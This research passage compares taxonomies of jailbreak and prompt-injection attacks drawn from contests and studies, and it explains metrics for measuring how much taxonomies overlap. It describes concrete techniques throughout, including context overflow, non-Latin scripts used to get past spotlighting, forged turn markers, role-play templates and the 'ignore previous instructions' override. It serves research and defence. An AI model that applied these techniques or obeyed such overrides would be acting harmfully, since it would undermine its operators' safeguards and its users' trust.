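Schulhoff and colleagues single out Context Overflow as a new attack. ChatGPT tended to print the target phrase and then keep talking, which didn't count as a success. One team realised that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including both the prompt and the answer. They padded their input with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only about five more, just enough for the phrase.

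The scoring rule made the attack worth its extra length. Under the formula, a 4,000-token prompt lost only 4 per cent of its points for length, while beating ChatGPT doubled them. The paper's worked example uses 10,000 instead of the formula's 100,000, but the doubling would still have outweighed the penalty. The trick has limited use outside the contest, since an attacker who wants a page of instructions gains nothing from a five-token answer.

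Competitors developed other techniques to get around a particular defence. In the challenge that put a backslash before every character, they found that the model could still follow instructions in Chinese, where each character carries more meaning than a Latin letter. A winning team in LLMail-Inject used a similar method against Spotlighting, writing in Japanese and Mandarin. These languages don't put spaces between words, so the defence had few places to insert its marker.

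In LLMail-Inject, five of the top teams explained their methods and organised much of what they knew by defence. To get past the LLM judge, teams joined several invented emails into a long, coherent thread or used HTML-like formatting. Against TaskTracker, they phrased the unwanted action as a natural follow-up to the summary. The text classifier was sensitive to special characters and code-like structures, so one team changed the layout and deliberately misspelled words. Most of the teams also imitated the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which made part of an email look like a new request from the user.

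The two target models also required different attacks. Phi-3 often followed direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually had to look like part of its task. A taxonomy based on the wording of the emails would put these attacks in different categories, even when the same team wrote them for the same purpose.

### Grouping attacks by program

Researchers used software because they had tens of thousands of attacks to sort. Toyer and colleagues began with 3,912 successful attacks. Of these, 2,326 seemed to extract the defender's instructions or code, and 1,586 seemed to gain access without the code. The team analysed the attacks with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together.

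The result was 41 topics. For each one, the team read ten random attacks and the most typical words, then wrote a description of the strategy. They dropped topics with no clear theme and merged similar ones, which left 16 strategies.

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Asks or orders the model to reveal its prompt or grant access | 374 |
| Repeated characters | Opens with the same characters many times over | 304 |
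| Response prefix | Has the model begin with a set phrase, often its usual rejection, and then print its prompt | 221 |
| End ambiguity | Suggests that the text before was unclear or wrong | 193 |
| Update instructions | Adds, changes or cancels instructions | 161 |
| Write code | Asks for code, pseudocode or a manual | 126 |
| Sentient door | Casts the model as a living door with a new access code | 109 |
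| artisanlib | Includes this rare string | 83 |
| Creative writing | Asks for a poem, rap or story containing the password | 52 |
| Access code placeholder | Enters a phrase like "correct access code" | 51 |
| Execute code | Asks the model to run code that prints the target phrase | 35 |
| Check understanding | Asks the model to explain its instructions | 31 |
| No spaces | Runs the words together | 29 |
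| Few-shot | Gives examples of access being granted | 26 |
| Roleplay | Casts the model as a being that reveals the password | 22 |
| Binary | Encodes the input in binary | 22 |

The counts add up to 1,839, so at least 53 per cent of the successful attacks weren't assigned to any named strategy. The team chose LDA because players often combined strategies in a single attack, but assigned an attack to a topic only if that topic's probability was at least 0.5. An attack's probabilities add up to 1, so it could almost never qualify for more than one topic, and an evenly mixed attack might not qualify for any. The team describes the counts as very rough estimates.

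The table also mixes general strategies with particular texts. Sentient door is a kind of role play, but LDA separates it because it groups attacks by shared words, and many players copied the same template. Artisanlib is a single string that GPT-3.5 Turbo had trouble repeating and that could make it ignore the defender's instructions.

Players could see every attack on their own account, so successful tricks soon spread. Over the nine weeks the team charted, the most popular approach changed from asking directly to the sentient door and then to artisanlib. To collect more varied attacks, the organisers made high-ranked players follow restrictions, such as using no vowels, when they attacked weaker accounts. But when choosing attacks to analyse, the team also discarded any suspected hijacking attack used against only one account, which again favoured popular attacks.

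Abdelnabi and colleagues used a blocklist in the second phase to discourage copying, and their corpus is harder to group. A clustering program sorted the unique prompts into 198 clusters but left out 92,615 of them, or 45 per cent, as too unlike any group. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign of diversity, and they may be right. But the program compared wording, and people trying to get past a blocklist have good reason to reword old ideas.

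The same team used a language model to label the broad strategy of most of the prompts as direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering. The organisers chose these labels after looking through some of the emails and wrote them into the model's instructions, so the labels didn't emerge from the data. The model also recorded whether each email was a clear attack, an unclear one or no attack. The unclear tag was for emails that a person would read as ordinary messages but that might still prompt the assistant to act.

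Among emails that had not already triggered the tool, the model tagged 17 per cent of first-phase prompts (23,911 of 137,946) and 43 per cent of second-phase prompts (13,796 of 32,169) as unclear. The share of disguised attacks more than doubled after the organisers strengthened the defences. The organisers changed many things at once, including the levels on offer, so the increase may not be due to the blocklist or any other single defence. Still, the most common type of attack in a contest clearly depends on the conditions attackers face.

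For a more detailed list, the team gave GPT-5.4 successful second-phase attacks in batches of ten. After each batch, the model updated a list of techniques and a prompt for writing new attacks, and it carried both into the next batch. It finished with 12 families:

- authority spoofing
- parser and boundary attacks, which disguise email text as the system's own control text
- tool-schema mimicry, which imitates the format of a tool call
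- task laundering, which hides the unwanted action among ordinary chores
- social pressure, such as urgency or a friendly tone that invites a reply
- contextual lookup, which has the assistant fetch a detail from another email
- forged summaries
- policy or runtime spoofing
- obfuscation, such as writing the recipient's address in a disguised form
- sparse structured content
- meta-prompt packaging
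- simulation or anti-forensics, which includes getting the assistant to delete the email afterwards.

The full title of one family lists a dozen different devices, so the model may have tended to add to existing families rather than start new ones. In WildTeaming's chat logs, GPT-4 did the opposite, often giving one idea several names. How finely a model divides the attacks may therefore depend on the procedure as much as on the attacks.

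The 12 families weren't checked by hand or used to label the corpus. To test the list, GPT-5.4 was asked to write 500 new attacks from it, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The test shows that the list is useful for writing attacks, but not that these are the right 12 divisions, since a different grouping of the same devices might have worked just as well.

### How often each family appeared and worked

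A smaller contest has the most complete labels. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 participants from a master's course in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English text. Participants could send several messages in a row, and conversations averaged about three adversarial prompts. The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations by hand, including failed attacks, and gave a conversation several labels when it combined techniques.

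Their taxonomy has seven families containing 31 techniques, some with further subdivisions. Six of the families are fairly close to their names:

- **Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios** covers role play, stories, and requests framed as harmless research or a game.
- **Goal-Conflicting Attacks** give the model a second aim that competes with its safety training, such as starting its answer with a set phrase.
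- **Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment** covers distractions, requests split into pieces and very long prompts.
- **Persuasion** includes appeals to authority, emotion and urgency, as well as threats.
- **Encoding & Obfuscation** changes the surface of the text.
- **Privilege Escalation** claims special rights or says that the model is already free of restrictions. It also includes typing in capitals to sound like a command.

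The name of the seventh category, **Data Poisoning Attacks**, could be misleading because "data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data. Here it means filling the conversation with false claims, bad examples or requests that gradually become more harmful. Gradually escalating requests takes several messages, so this technique could hardly have come from a contest like HackAPrompt, where each attempt was a single input.

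| Family | Conversations | Share of all | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation & fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 45.7% | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 21.2% | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 14.5% | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding & obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11 | 11.0% |
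| *No technique* | 110 | 8.1% | 7 | 6.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | 51 | 3.7% | 12 | 23.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because of the multiple labels. The last two rows are outside the seven families. "No technique" covers people who simply asked for what they wanted, and "automatic attacks" covers ready-made strings that earlier researchers found with search programs.

Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, appearing in about half of the conversations, but data poisoning had the highest success rate of the seven, at 17.2 per cent. Encoding had the lowest, at 9.4 per cent. These two rates are based on only 34 and 13 successes, and the rates in between differ by only a few percentage points, so another group of students could easily produce a different order. A conversation can also belong to more than one family, so a success that combined role play with a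 goal conflict counts for both.

The results for individual techniques are more uneven. Role play was the most frequent component of combined attacks, with 331 occurrences, and in 240 of them attackers told the model to act as another AI. Prefix injection, which usually specifies the opening words of the answer, succeeded in 31.1 per cent of the conversations that combined it with other techniques. The DAN template worked in 7 of 22 attempts.

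Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy helps a model recognise attacks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9 per cent without the taxonomy and 78.0 per cent with it. It did much worse at naming the techniques. With the taxonomy in its instructions, it found on average only 26 per cent of the families that the human annotators had assigned, compared with 22 per cent without it. The taxonomy's definitions improved detection but evidently weren't enough for GPT-5 to classify the attacks as the annotators had.

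### What happened to harm categories

None of these contests could reveal harm categories as they did strategies, because the organisers chose the attackers' goals beforehand. Pfister and colleagues use two terms from earlier work to separate goals from techniques. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to do, and the trigger is the technique that helps get the model to do it. Their examples of triggers are phrases that cancel earlier instructions, obfuscation such as leetspeak (numbers in place of letters), ciphers, role play and adversarial tokens. In Gandalf, the goal is always to get the password, so the data can reveal a variety of triggers but little about what attackers want outside the game.

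Schulhoff and colleagues list six intents behind prompt hacking: leaking a prompt, reconstructing training data, causing malicious actions, generating harmful information, wasting an application's tokens and denying service to other users. The list comes from earlier research, not from what competitors did. The contest tested prompt leaking directly, but it tested malicious actions and harmful information only indirectly, by asking competitors to make a model print a forbidden phrase. The reasoning was that someone who can make a model print one such phrase may also be able to make it print another.

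Giarrusso and colleagues set nine tasks in three areas:

- attacks on data, which meant eliciting gender bias, ethnic bias or private information
- attacks on the model, which meant getting advice that could cause physical or non-physical harm, or inducing false statements
- attacks on infrastructure, which meant breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, revealing a hidden word or extracting the system prompt.

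Success rates varied widely by goal. Attempts to break an arbitrary rule succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for the whole contest, so a technique that people often used on that task would look more effective than it was. Only one technique, presenting the request in a harmless context, succeeded at least once on all nine tasks.

Contest rules also limited which harms could appear. Toyer and colleagues banned hateful and lewd submissions, and acknowledge that they may have missed strategies that depend on such language. Abdelnabi and colleagues also banned offensive content. Sexual role play, a category in WildTeaming's chat logs, would have broken the rules of both contests.

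Toyer and colleagues tested whether strategies from the *Tensor Trust* game work for other goals. They adapted three attacks to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Bard for a joke about Kim Jong Un, which all three refused when asked directly, and tried ten phrasings of the request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than a block of irrelevant text. On some applications, getting instructions for a bomb took further changes by hand, such as asking for a story.

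## How can the overlap between two taxonomies be measured?

Names such as role play and obfuscation recur in lists made from forum posts, chat logs and competitions. There are several ways to measure how much two lists really share. Some need only the lists, while others need a set of attacks sorted under both, which takes far more work but gives a better answer.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Two teams sort the same ten attacks, numbered 1 to 10, into categories. Scheme A puts attacks 1–5 under role play and 6–10 under encoding. Scheme B puts 1–4 under fiction, 5–7 under persuasion and 8–10 under obfuscation.

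### Matching categories by definition

To make a crosswalk, a mapper reads the definitions in one list and looks for counterparts in the other, without needing any attack data. In the example, most mappers would pair role play with fiction and encoding with obfuscation, and find no match for persuasion.

Coverage is the share of one list's categories that have a match in the other, so it depends on which list you start from. Scheme B covers both of A's categories (100 per cent), while A covers two of B's three (67 per cent).

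How much two taxonomies overlap can depend on which one is checked against the other, and the difference matters in practice. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks the AI risks that companies mention in their annual reports, using a fixed list of ten categories. To check the list, the team had a language model label 100 mentions of risk without seeing the categories. The model produced 107 labels for 96 mentions, many of them near-duplicates, and the team merged these by hand into eight themes. Six themes matched a fixed category directly, while the other two, data governance and model ethics, had only a near match. The fixed list covers 75 per cent of the themes, or all of them if near matches count. In the other direction, the themes cover six of the ten fixed categories. The team concludes that its list misses no major theme in the sample, but says that the test doesn't validate the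 four categories that never came up.

Coverage also depends on whether several categories in one taxonomy may match the same category in the other. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads the logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and lists the ways they fail. For one collection of logs, it produced 29 failure codes. A matching step then paired 28 of them with the closest of 20 categories that people had written for the same logs, so some codes shared a category.

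That is 97 per cent coverage, but 22 of the 28 matched codes went to five of the 20 categories. The other six could match at most six more categories, so the software's list covers at most 11 of the 20. A one-to-one matching rule would have found at most 11 matches instead of 28.

Some crosswalks record how closely categories match. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents with ten existing classifications and marks each match as full, partial or absent. Two of the 15 categories, operational failures and strategic failures, have no full match in any classification. Operational failures have partial matches in two classifications and strategic failures in three, so the measured overlap depends on whether partial matches count.

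*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) separates exact and close matches from weaker ones, where one category is broader or narrower than the other or only related to it. Its summary table rates each broad category by the best match among its subcategories, so a category with one well-matched subcategory and several unmatched ones would get the top mark.

### The mapper's freedom

Damianakis and Psounis use a more detailed notation in the crosswalk for PIAtlas. A plus sign means an earlier category combines several of their techniques, and "or" means the placement depends on the prompt. They also mark categories that lie wholly or partly outside their axis.

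The mapping of Liu and colleagues' ten jailbreak patterns to PIAtlas shows how much interpretation a crosswalk involves. Only four patterns match a single PIAtlas category, and the other six are given alternatives. Research Experiment, for example, counts as social engineering if the user claims to be running a study and as scenario framing if the prompt describes a fictional laboratory. Superior Model is labelled a "closest match" because the original definition is vague. Logical Reasoning has a single match, but the mappers note that the original paper gives no example of it.

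A mapper can be generous or strict with such cases, and the choice often suits the purpose of the crosswalk. Damianakis and Psounis wanted to test whether six classes were enough, and they found that no earlier category required a seventh class. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* looked for risks that other classifications overlook, and found some. Both results may be right, but in each case the mappers were also judging their own taxonomy. A second mapper with no stake in either list, working independently, would show how much the result depends on who does the mapping.

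The mapper also decides which categories to leave out of the count. Damianakis and Psounis placed 779 of the 1,488 earlier categories in at least one of their classes and set the other 709 aside as belonging to other axes. Their coverage is therefore 52 per cent of all the categories, or 100 per cent of those they considered relevant.

A crosswalk can also pair categories that aren't the same kind of thing. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) argues that most crosswalks between the EU's AI Act, an international management standard and a voluntary American framework match individual requirements but pay too little attention to differences in legal status, whom the rules govern and what counts as a risk. The resulting errors can go unnoticed because a faulty row in the table looks just like a sound one. The same problem arises with attacks when a mapper pairs a category defined by wording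 with one defined by the attacker's goal.

### The Jaccard index

Coverage gives two numbers for each pair of lists. The Jaccard index gives one, by dividing the number of shared categories by the number of distinct categories in both lists together:

Jaccard = shared / (categories in A + categories in B − shared)

For the ten attacks, the score is 2 / (2 + 3 − 2), or 0.67. A score of 1 means every category has a partner, and 0 means none does.

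The index depends on the mapper's decisions, even when every attack stays in its original category. A strict mapper might treat role play and fiction as different, since a person can ask for a story without giving the model a part in it. That leaves one match among four distinct categories, a score of 0.25. A generous mapper might treat fiction and persuasion as two halves of role play, which gives both lists the same two families and a score of 1.

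Differences in length also lower the Jaccard index. Software from Cemri and colleagues produced 13 failure codes for agents solving university-level mathematics problems and 44 for agents doing tasks on a computer's command line. Even if all 13 had a match among the 44, the index would be only 13/44, or 0.30.

The same team compared six such domains, including competitive programming and a simulated marketplace, to see whether the software was producing the same general checklist each time. The average Jaccard index between two domains' full lists was 0.14, about what two lists of 16 codes would get with four in common. The paper describes this as sharing only 14 per cent of their codes, which slightly understates the overlap, since each list in that example shares a quarter of its codes with the other.

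The team then projected each list onto a fixed set of common failures, such as looping, running out of context and breaking the required format. The average rose to 0.50, though the agents' logs were unchanged. The projection records only which common failures a list includes, so failures specific to one domain, such as breaking a physical law in a science answer, no longer lower the score. Part of the rise therefore comes from the researchers' choice of failures that cut across domains.

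Cemri and colleagues conclude that the domains share broad families of failure but almost no specific failures. That is plausible, though the index can't fully separate differences between domains from differences between runs of the software. The score for two separate runs on a single domain would help separate them.

Overlap scores can also vary widely around their average. For system-level codes alone, which describe faults in how an agent is set up, the average was 0.47, but scores for individual pairs of domains ranged from 0 to 1. Each list had only four to ten codes, so one extra match could change a score noticeably.

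Broad categories make agreement easier because they remove boundaries. Two analysts who disagree about whether an attack is a persona or a scenario can still agree that it is role play. Broad definitions also make it easier for someone mapping one taxonomy to another to find a match. When Cemri and colleagues compared labels from a panel of language models with those of human experts, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.725 for three broad areas of failure and about 0.34 for 20 narrow categories. All taxonomies would match if each had only one category called "attack", but that category would not distinguish one attack from another.

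### Sorting the same attacks twice

Sorting the ten attacks under both schemes gives this table, in which each cell counts the attacks that got that pair of labels.

| | Fiction | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Encoding | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The Rand index ignores the labels and looks at pairs of attacks. Ten attacks make 45 pairs. Two schemes agree on a pair if both put the two attacks together or both keep them apart:

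Rand = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

Both schemes group the same ten pairs of attacks together: six within attacks 1–4, one from attacks 6 and 7, and three within attacks 8–10. Both also separate another 23 pairs. The schemes therefore match on 33 of the 45 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.73.

Much of this apparently strong agreement would arise by chance. Scheme A puts 20 of the 45 pairs together and scheme B puts 12 together. If the schemes were unrelated, about 20 × 12 / 45 = 5.3 pairs would be together in both and 25 × 33 / 45 = 18.3 would be apart in both. Unrelated schemes with categories of these sizes would therefore score about 0.53.

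The problem gets worse as lists get longer, because schemes with many categories keep most pairs of items apart, and the plain Rand index counts this as agreement. If two schemes each sort a large collection at random into ten equal categories, they agree on about 82 per cent of pairs. With two categories each, they agree on about 50 per cent.

The adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales what is left:

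Adjusted Rand = (Rand − expected Rand) / (1 − expected Rand)

For the example, this is (0.733 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526), or 0.44. A score of 1 still means identical groups, but 0 now means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score can be negative if two sortings agree less than chance would predict (*Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy*, 2017).

The example therefore scores 100 per cent on coverage in one direction, 0.67 on the Jaccard index and 0.44 on the adjusted Rand index. The crosswalk does not show that scheme B's persuasion category contains attacks from both of scheme A's categories. Somebody has to sort the attacks to find this out.

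### Adjusted mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing an attack's category in one scheme reduces uncertainty about its category in the other. For example, if most attacks labeled role play in scheme A are labeled fiction in scheme B, and none are labeled obfuscation, then knowing that an attack is role play in scheme A helps predict its label in scheme B.

Entropy measures how unpredictable an attack's category is. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over a scheme's categories, where *p* is each category's share of the attacks. Scheme A has an entropy of 0.693, scheme B has 1.089, and the combined labels have 1.280. The mutual information is 0.693 + 1.089 − 1.280 = 0.502.

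This also needs a correction for chance. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, generated random sortings of 100 objects and found that even a normalised version of mutual information had no constant baseline. The score for unrelated sortings changed with the number of categories. The adjusted version subtracts the expected value, as the adjusted Rand index does:

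Adjusted mutual information = (information − expected information) / (maximum information − expected information)

With the average of the two entropies as the maximum, the example gives (0.502 − 0.136) / (0.891 − 0.136), or 0.49.

Romano and colleagues show that the two adjusted measures belong to one family. They recommend the adjusted Rand index when the reference categories are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when the reference is unbalanced and includes small categories. Lists of attacks are usually unbalanced, with a few dominant categories and many rare ones, as in the ten patterns of Liu and colleagues.

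### Choices that still change the score

Calculating an adjusted score leaves less to a mapper's judgment, but it still requires some choices, including what "chance" means. The usual method keeps the size of every category fixed and shuffles the attacks among them. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes two alternatives, one that draws from all possible sortings with the same number of categories and one that draws from all possible sortings with any number of categories. For the ten attacks, the adjusted Rand index is 0.44 with the usual method, 0.47 with the first alternative and only 0.11 with the second, because most of the possible sortings split ten attacks into many small groups and so keep most pairs apart. The second alternative seems too harsh for attack taxonomies, since teams choose a manageable number of categories. A paper that reports a score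 should still say which baseline it used. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) lists this dependence on the baseline and a loss of interpretability as drawbacks of correcting for chance.

Adjusted mutual information also depends on which upper bound is used as the maximum in its formula. Several are available, according to *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014). The example scores 0.66 if the smaller of the two entropies replaces their average, and 0.38 if the larger one does.

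Merging categories matters as much here as in a crosswalk, but it doesn't always raise the score. Suppose scheme B had two categories instead of three, with persuasion merged into one of the others.

| Scheme B | Jaccard | Rand | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, persuasion, obfuscation | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Persuasion folded into fiction | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Persuasion folded into obfuscation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

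Merging persuasion into fiction is the natural choice, because both kinds of attack use ordinary language to change how the request looks. Each scheme then has two categories that match by name, and the Jaccard index is 1. But the adjusted Rand index falls to 0.29, because two of the three persuasion attacks were encoding attacks in scheme A. Merging persuasion into obfuscation seems less natural but raises the adjusted Rand index to 0.60. Trying both mergers and reporting only the higher score would therefore give a respectable result for a strange taxonomy.

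How analysts handle hard-to-classify attacks has a similar effect. If they drop attack 5, the only role-play attack that scheme B calls persuasion, the adjusted Rand index rises from 0.44 to 0.65. If they relabel it as fiction, the index rises to 0.72. Ten attacks are far too few for a real comparison, but the problem remains in a larger collection if many attacks fit neither scheme well and the analysts leave them out.

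A low score can also come from careless sorting. Two analysts who sort the same attacks with the same scheme will rarely agree completely, and two different schemes are unlikely to match more closely. The score between analysts who share a scheme is therefore a more realistic maximum than 1.

Both adjusted measures, in their standard form, assume that every attack has exactly one category, but many attacks combine several techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis compared their labels with groups made by software, they treated each distinct combination of labels as a separate category. That produced 631 categories for 4,663 texts, or about seven texts per category. They note that two texts that share most of their techniques then count as completely different, which makes the adjusted Rand index very strict. The 2014 paper on overlapping clusters extends the measures to items that belong to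 several groups.

A simpler solution is to calculate the Jaccard index for the attacks in each pair of categories. In the example, role play and fiction share four of the five attacks that are in either category, so they score 0.80. Encoding and obfuscation score 0.60. Each attack can have any number of labels, and the resulting crosswalk reflects how people sorted the attacks instead of how they defined the categories. The two methods give different matches for persuasion. Its definition seems closest to that of role play, but the two categories share only one attack and score 0.14, while persuasion and encoding score 0.33.

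## Which strategies recur across the lists, and which do not?

A crosswalk matches categories using only their definitions, so it can compare lists made from very different material. The table below compares four lists: the 10 patterns that Liu and colleagues found in posted jailbreaks, the 12 strategies that Inie and colleagues drew from interviews, the 29 techniques that Schulhoff and colleagues compiled for HackAPrompt, and the 7 families that Giarrusso and colleagues used for their students' attacks.

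Each row is one strategy. A match is close if a category's definition or examples describe that strategy, and partial if only some of the attacks in the category would qualify. "None" means that no category covers it. The table compares each strategy with Giarrusso and colleagues' whole families, so one of their 31 narrower techniques may fit a row better than its family does.

### Four lists side by side

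| Strategy | Liu and colleagues | Inie and colleagues | Schulhoff and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and fiction | Character Role Play, Research Experiment | Roleplaying, World building, Switching genres | Cognitive Hacking, Virtualization | Impersonation & Fictional Scenarios | Close in all four |
| Disguising the request as another task | Translation, Program Execution, Text Continuation, Logical Reasoning | Distraction | Task Deflection | Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment (partial) | Close in three, partial in one |
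| Encoding and obfuscation | Translation, Program Execution (partial) | Code & encode | Obfuscation | Encoding & Obfuscation | Close in three, partial in one |
| Overriding earlier instructions | None | Prompt injection | Context Ignoring | Goal-Conflicting Attacks (partial) | Close in two, partial in one, absent from one |
| Claiming a privileged mode | Sudo Mode, Superior Model, Simulate Jailbreaking | Strong arm attack (partial) | None | Privilege Escalation | Close in two, partial in one, absent from one |
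| Persuasion | Assumed Responsibility (partial) | Persuasion & manipulation | None | Persuasion | Close in two, partial in one, absent from one |
| Dictating the form of the answer | Text Continuation (partial) | Code & encode (partial) | Refusal Suppression, Style Injection | Goal-Conflicting Attacks | Close in two, partial in two |
| Splitting the request | None | None | Payload Splitting | Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment | Close in two, absent from two |
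| Overloading the context | None | None | Context Overflow (partial) | Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment | Close in one, partial in one, absent from two |
| Data poisoning | None | Escalating, Give examples (partial) | Few Shot, Virtualization (partial) | Data Poisoning Attacks | Close in one, partial in two, absent from one |
| Regenerating answers | None | Scattershot | None | None | Close in one, absent from three |
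| Socratic questioning | None | Socratic questioning | None | None | Close in one, absent from three |

Of the 48 cells, 24 are close matches, 10 are partial and 14 are empty. If a row counts as shared only when both lists have a close match, the Jaccard index for a pair of lists averages 0.31, ranging from 0.22 for Liu and Giarrusso to 0.44 for Inie and Schulhoff. If partial matches also count, the average rises to 0.59, and the highest score is 0.80, for Schulhoff and Giarrusso.

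Even the lower average slightly overstates how often strategies recur, because the table leaves out categories that fit no row. The interview study has two, Stylizing and Meta-prompting. HackAPrompt has more, including Simple Instruction, Instruction Repetition and Recursive Prompt Hacking, in which the attacker targets a second model that checks the first one's output.

### Role play and fiction

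All four lists describe this strategy as a change of setting, so the match between them doesn't depend on similar category names. Liu and colleagues define pretending as changing the conversation's background while keeping the attacker's question. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues that many attacks come down to reframing the request "in a context that is innocuous". Schulhoff and colleagues describe Cognitive Hacking as creating a setting that makes the model easier to control, and Giarrusso and colleagues put personas, stories and games in one family.

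The lists agree much less on how to divide the family. Liu and colleagues have one pattern for personas and another for imitated experiments. HackAPrompt has two techniques, one of which builds up the setting over several messages. The interview study has five strategies in two groups. In the strategy called Emulations, the attacker asks the model to imagine a computer. One interviewee explained that if an imaginary website fails to load, you tell the model that it works. This could count as either role play or Program Execution under Liu and colleagues' patterns.

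Lists that share a category name can define it differently. Damianakis and Psounis found a category called "virtualization" in HackAPrompt, in lists by Kang and colleagues (2024) and Rossi and colleagues (2024), and in CyberSecEval, a set of security tests for language models. They place all four under changes of situation. In HackAPrompt, the word means a persona that may develop gradually. Kang and colleagues use it for a story or script, Rossi and colleagues use it for anything from a developer mode to a simulated machine, and CyberSecEval uses it for fictional and hypothetical scenes.

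Role play is also missing from some lists. Open-Prompt-Injection, a formal scheme from 2024, has five attack types, which Damianakis and Psounis map to plain instructions and imitated formatting. HouYi, a 2023 method for attacking applications built on language models, adds only changes of language and demands about the answer's format. Both schemes cover only prompt injection. The four lists in the table all include jailbreaks or draw on jailbreak research, so they probably make role play look more common than it is.

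### Disguised tasks, encoding and translation

The second row of the table is not obviously a recurring strategy, because the four lists use four different names for it. Liu and colleagues call it attention shifting, and it appears as Distraction in the interview study and Task Deflection in HackAPrompt. In all three, the request looks like some other task. The match with Giarrusso and colleagues is only partial because their family includes distractions but also very long prompts, which needn't disguise the request.

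Encoding matches closely in three lists. The clearest shared examples are ciphers and codes such as Base64, which the interview study and HackAPrompt both include. The match is less exact elsewhere because Inie and colleagues define Code & encode as the use of code or encodings for either the input or the output. One of their interviewees asked for SQL, a database language, that would fill a table with a list of crimes. That request is stated openly and the attack relies on the form of the answer, so Code & encode appears in two rows.

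Liu and colleagues have no category for encoded text. Two of their categories partly match it, but only for some prompts. Program Execution hides a question inside code, which changes how the request looks but also gives the model a different task.

Translation is the clearest example of one word covering several things, since three studies place it in different families. Liu and colleagues treat it as attention shifting, and HackAPrompt includes it in Obfuscation. In the interview study, asking the model to translate something is an example of Distraction, which belongs to Persuasion & manipulation.

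The codebook of Damianakis and Psounis separates two uses of translation in attacks. If the attacker asks the model to translate a harmful text, the translation is a task, and the attack counts as a way of giving an instruction. If the attacker writes the request itself in another language, the translation hides the request, and the attack counts as obfuscation. The one translation prompt that Liu and colleagues found set up a scenario in one language and got the answer through another, so Damianakis and Psounis allow it to be classified as either the task alone or both uses together.

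### Overrides and privileged modes

Overriding instructions and claiming a privileged mode each have close matches in only two lists, and not the same two. Both try to remove the rules directly, so they could be counted as one strategy, which would have at least one close match in every list.

The close matches for overrides are the interview study's "ignore previous instructions" technique and HackAPrompt's Context Ignoring. Liu and colleagues have no such pattern. One of their two prompts without pretending does tell the model to ignore OpenAI's content policies, but they classify that prompt as privilege escalation. Giarrusso and colleagues' Goal-Conflicting family is a partial match because it is defined by an attack's effect, a clash between two aims. An order to drop the earlier rules could produce that clash, but so could many other instructions.

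The close matches for privileged modes are three patterns in Liu and colleagues' list and a family called Privilege Escalation in Giarrusso and colleagues' list. The interview study by Inie and colleagues includes the idea but has no category for it. One interviewee typed an administrator's override in capitals, which the study calls a strong arm attack and places under Prompt injection, next to ignoring instructions. Another told the model that it was entering a special training mode without the usual safety rules, which the study uses as an example of World building. HackAPrompt's nearest technique, Special Case, isn't a match because it doesn't involve claiming a rank or a change of mode.

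The combined category therefore appears in all four lists only because each half fills the gaps in the other. The lists also classify privileged modes differently. Liu and Giarrusso treat them as a separate type, while the interview study splits them between injection and invented worlds. Damianakis and Psounis group them with personas, as claims about the model's situation, and group overrides with plain commands. JailbreakLens coded prompts sentence by sentence and found that privilege escalation prompts consist largely of character descriptions, which supports grouping privileged modes with personas.

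### Persuasion

The interview study and the taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues both describe persuasion as ways of swaying a person, but they list very different techniques under that heading.

| Technique | Category in Inie and colleagues | Category in Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting the model | Persuasion & manipulation | Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment |
| Escalating small requests | Persuasion & manipulation | Data Poisoning Attacks |
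| Claiming good intentions | Persuasion & manipulation | Probably Persuasion |
| Claiming authority | Roleplaying | Persuasion |
| Typing in capitals | Stylizing | Privilege Escalation |

The persuasion categories in the two taxonomies agree in name and definition but would cover quite different attacks. The interview study lists three techniques under Persuasion & manipulation, and the other taxonomy would put at most one of them under Persuasion. The other taxonomy counts appeals to authority as Persuasion, while the interview study would put them under Roleplaying.

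Whether Liu and colleagues have a category for persuasion depends on how one reads Assumed Responsibility, which they define vaguely. Damianakis and Psounis read it as shifting the blame or appealing to a duty to help. Both are reasons to comply, so they count as persuasion. Since 62 of the 78 prompts have this label, persuasion appears in most of the collection under that reading and has no category there otherwise.

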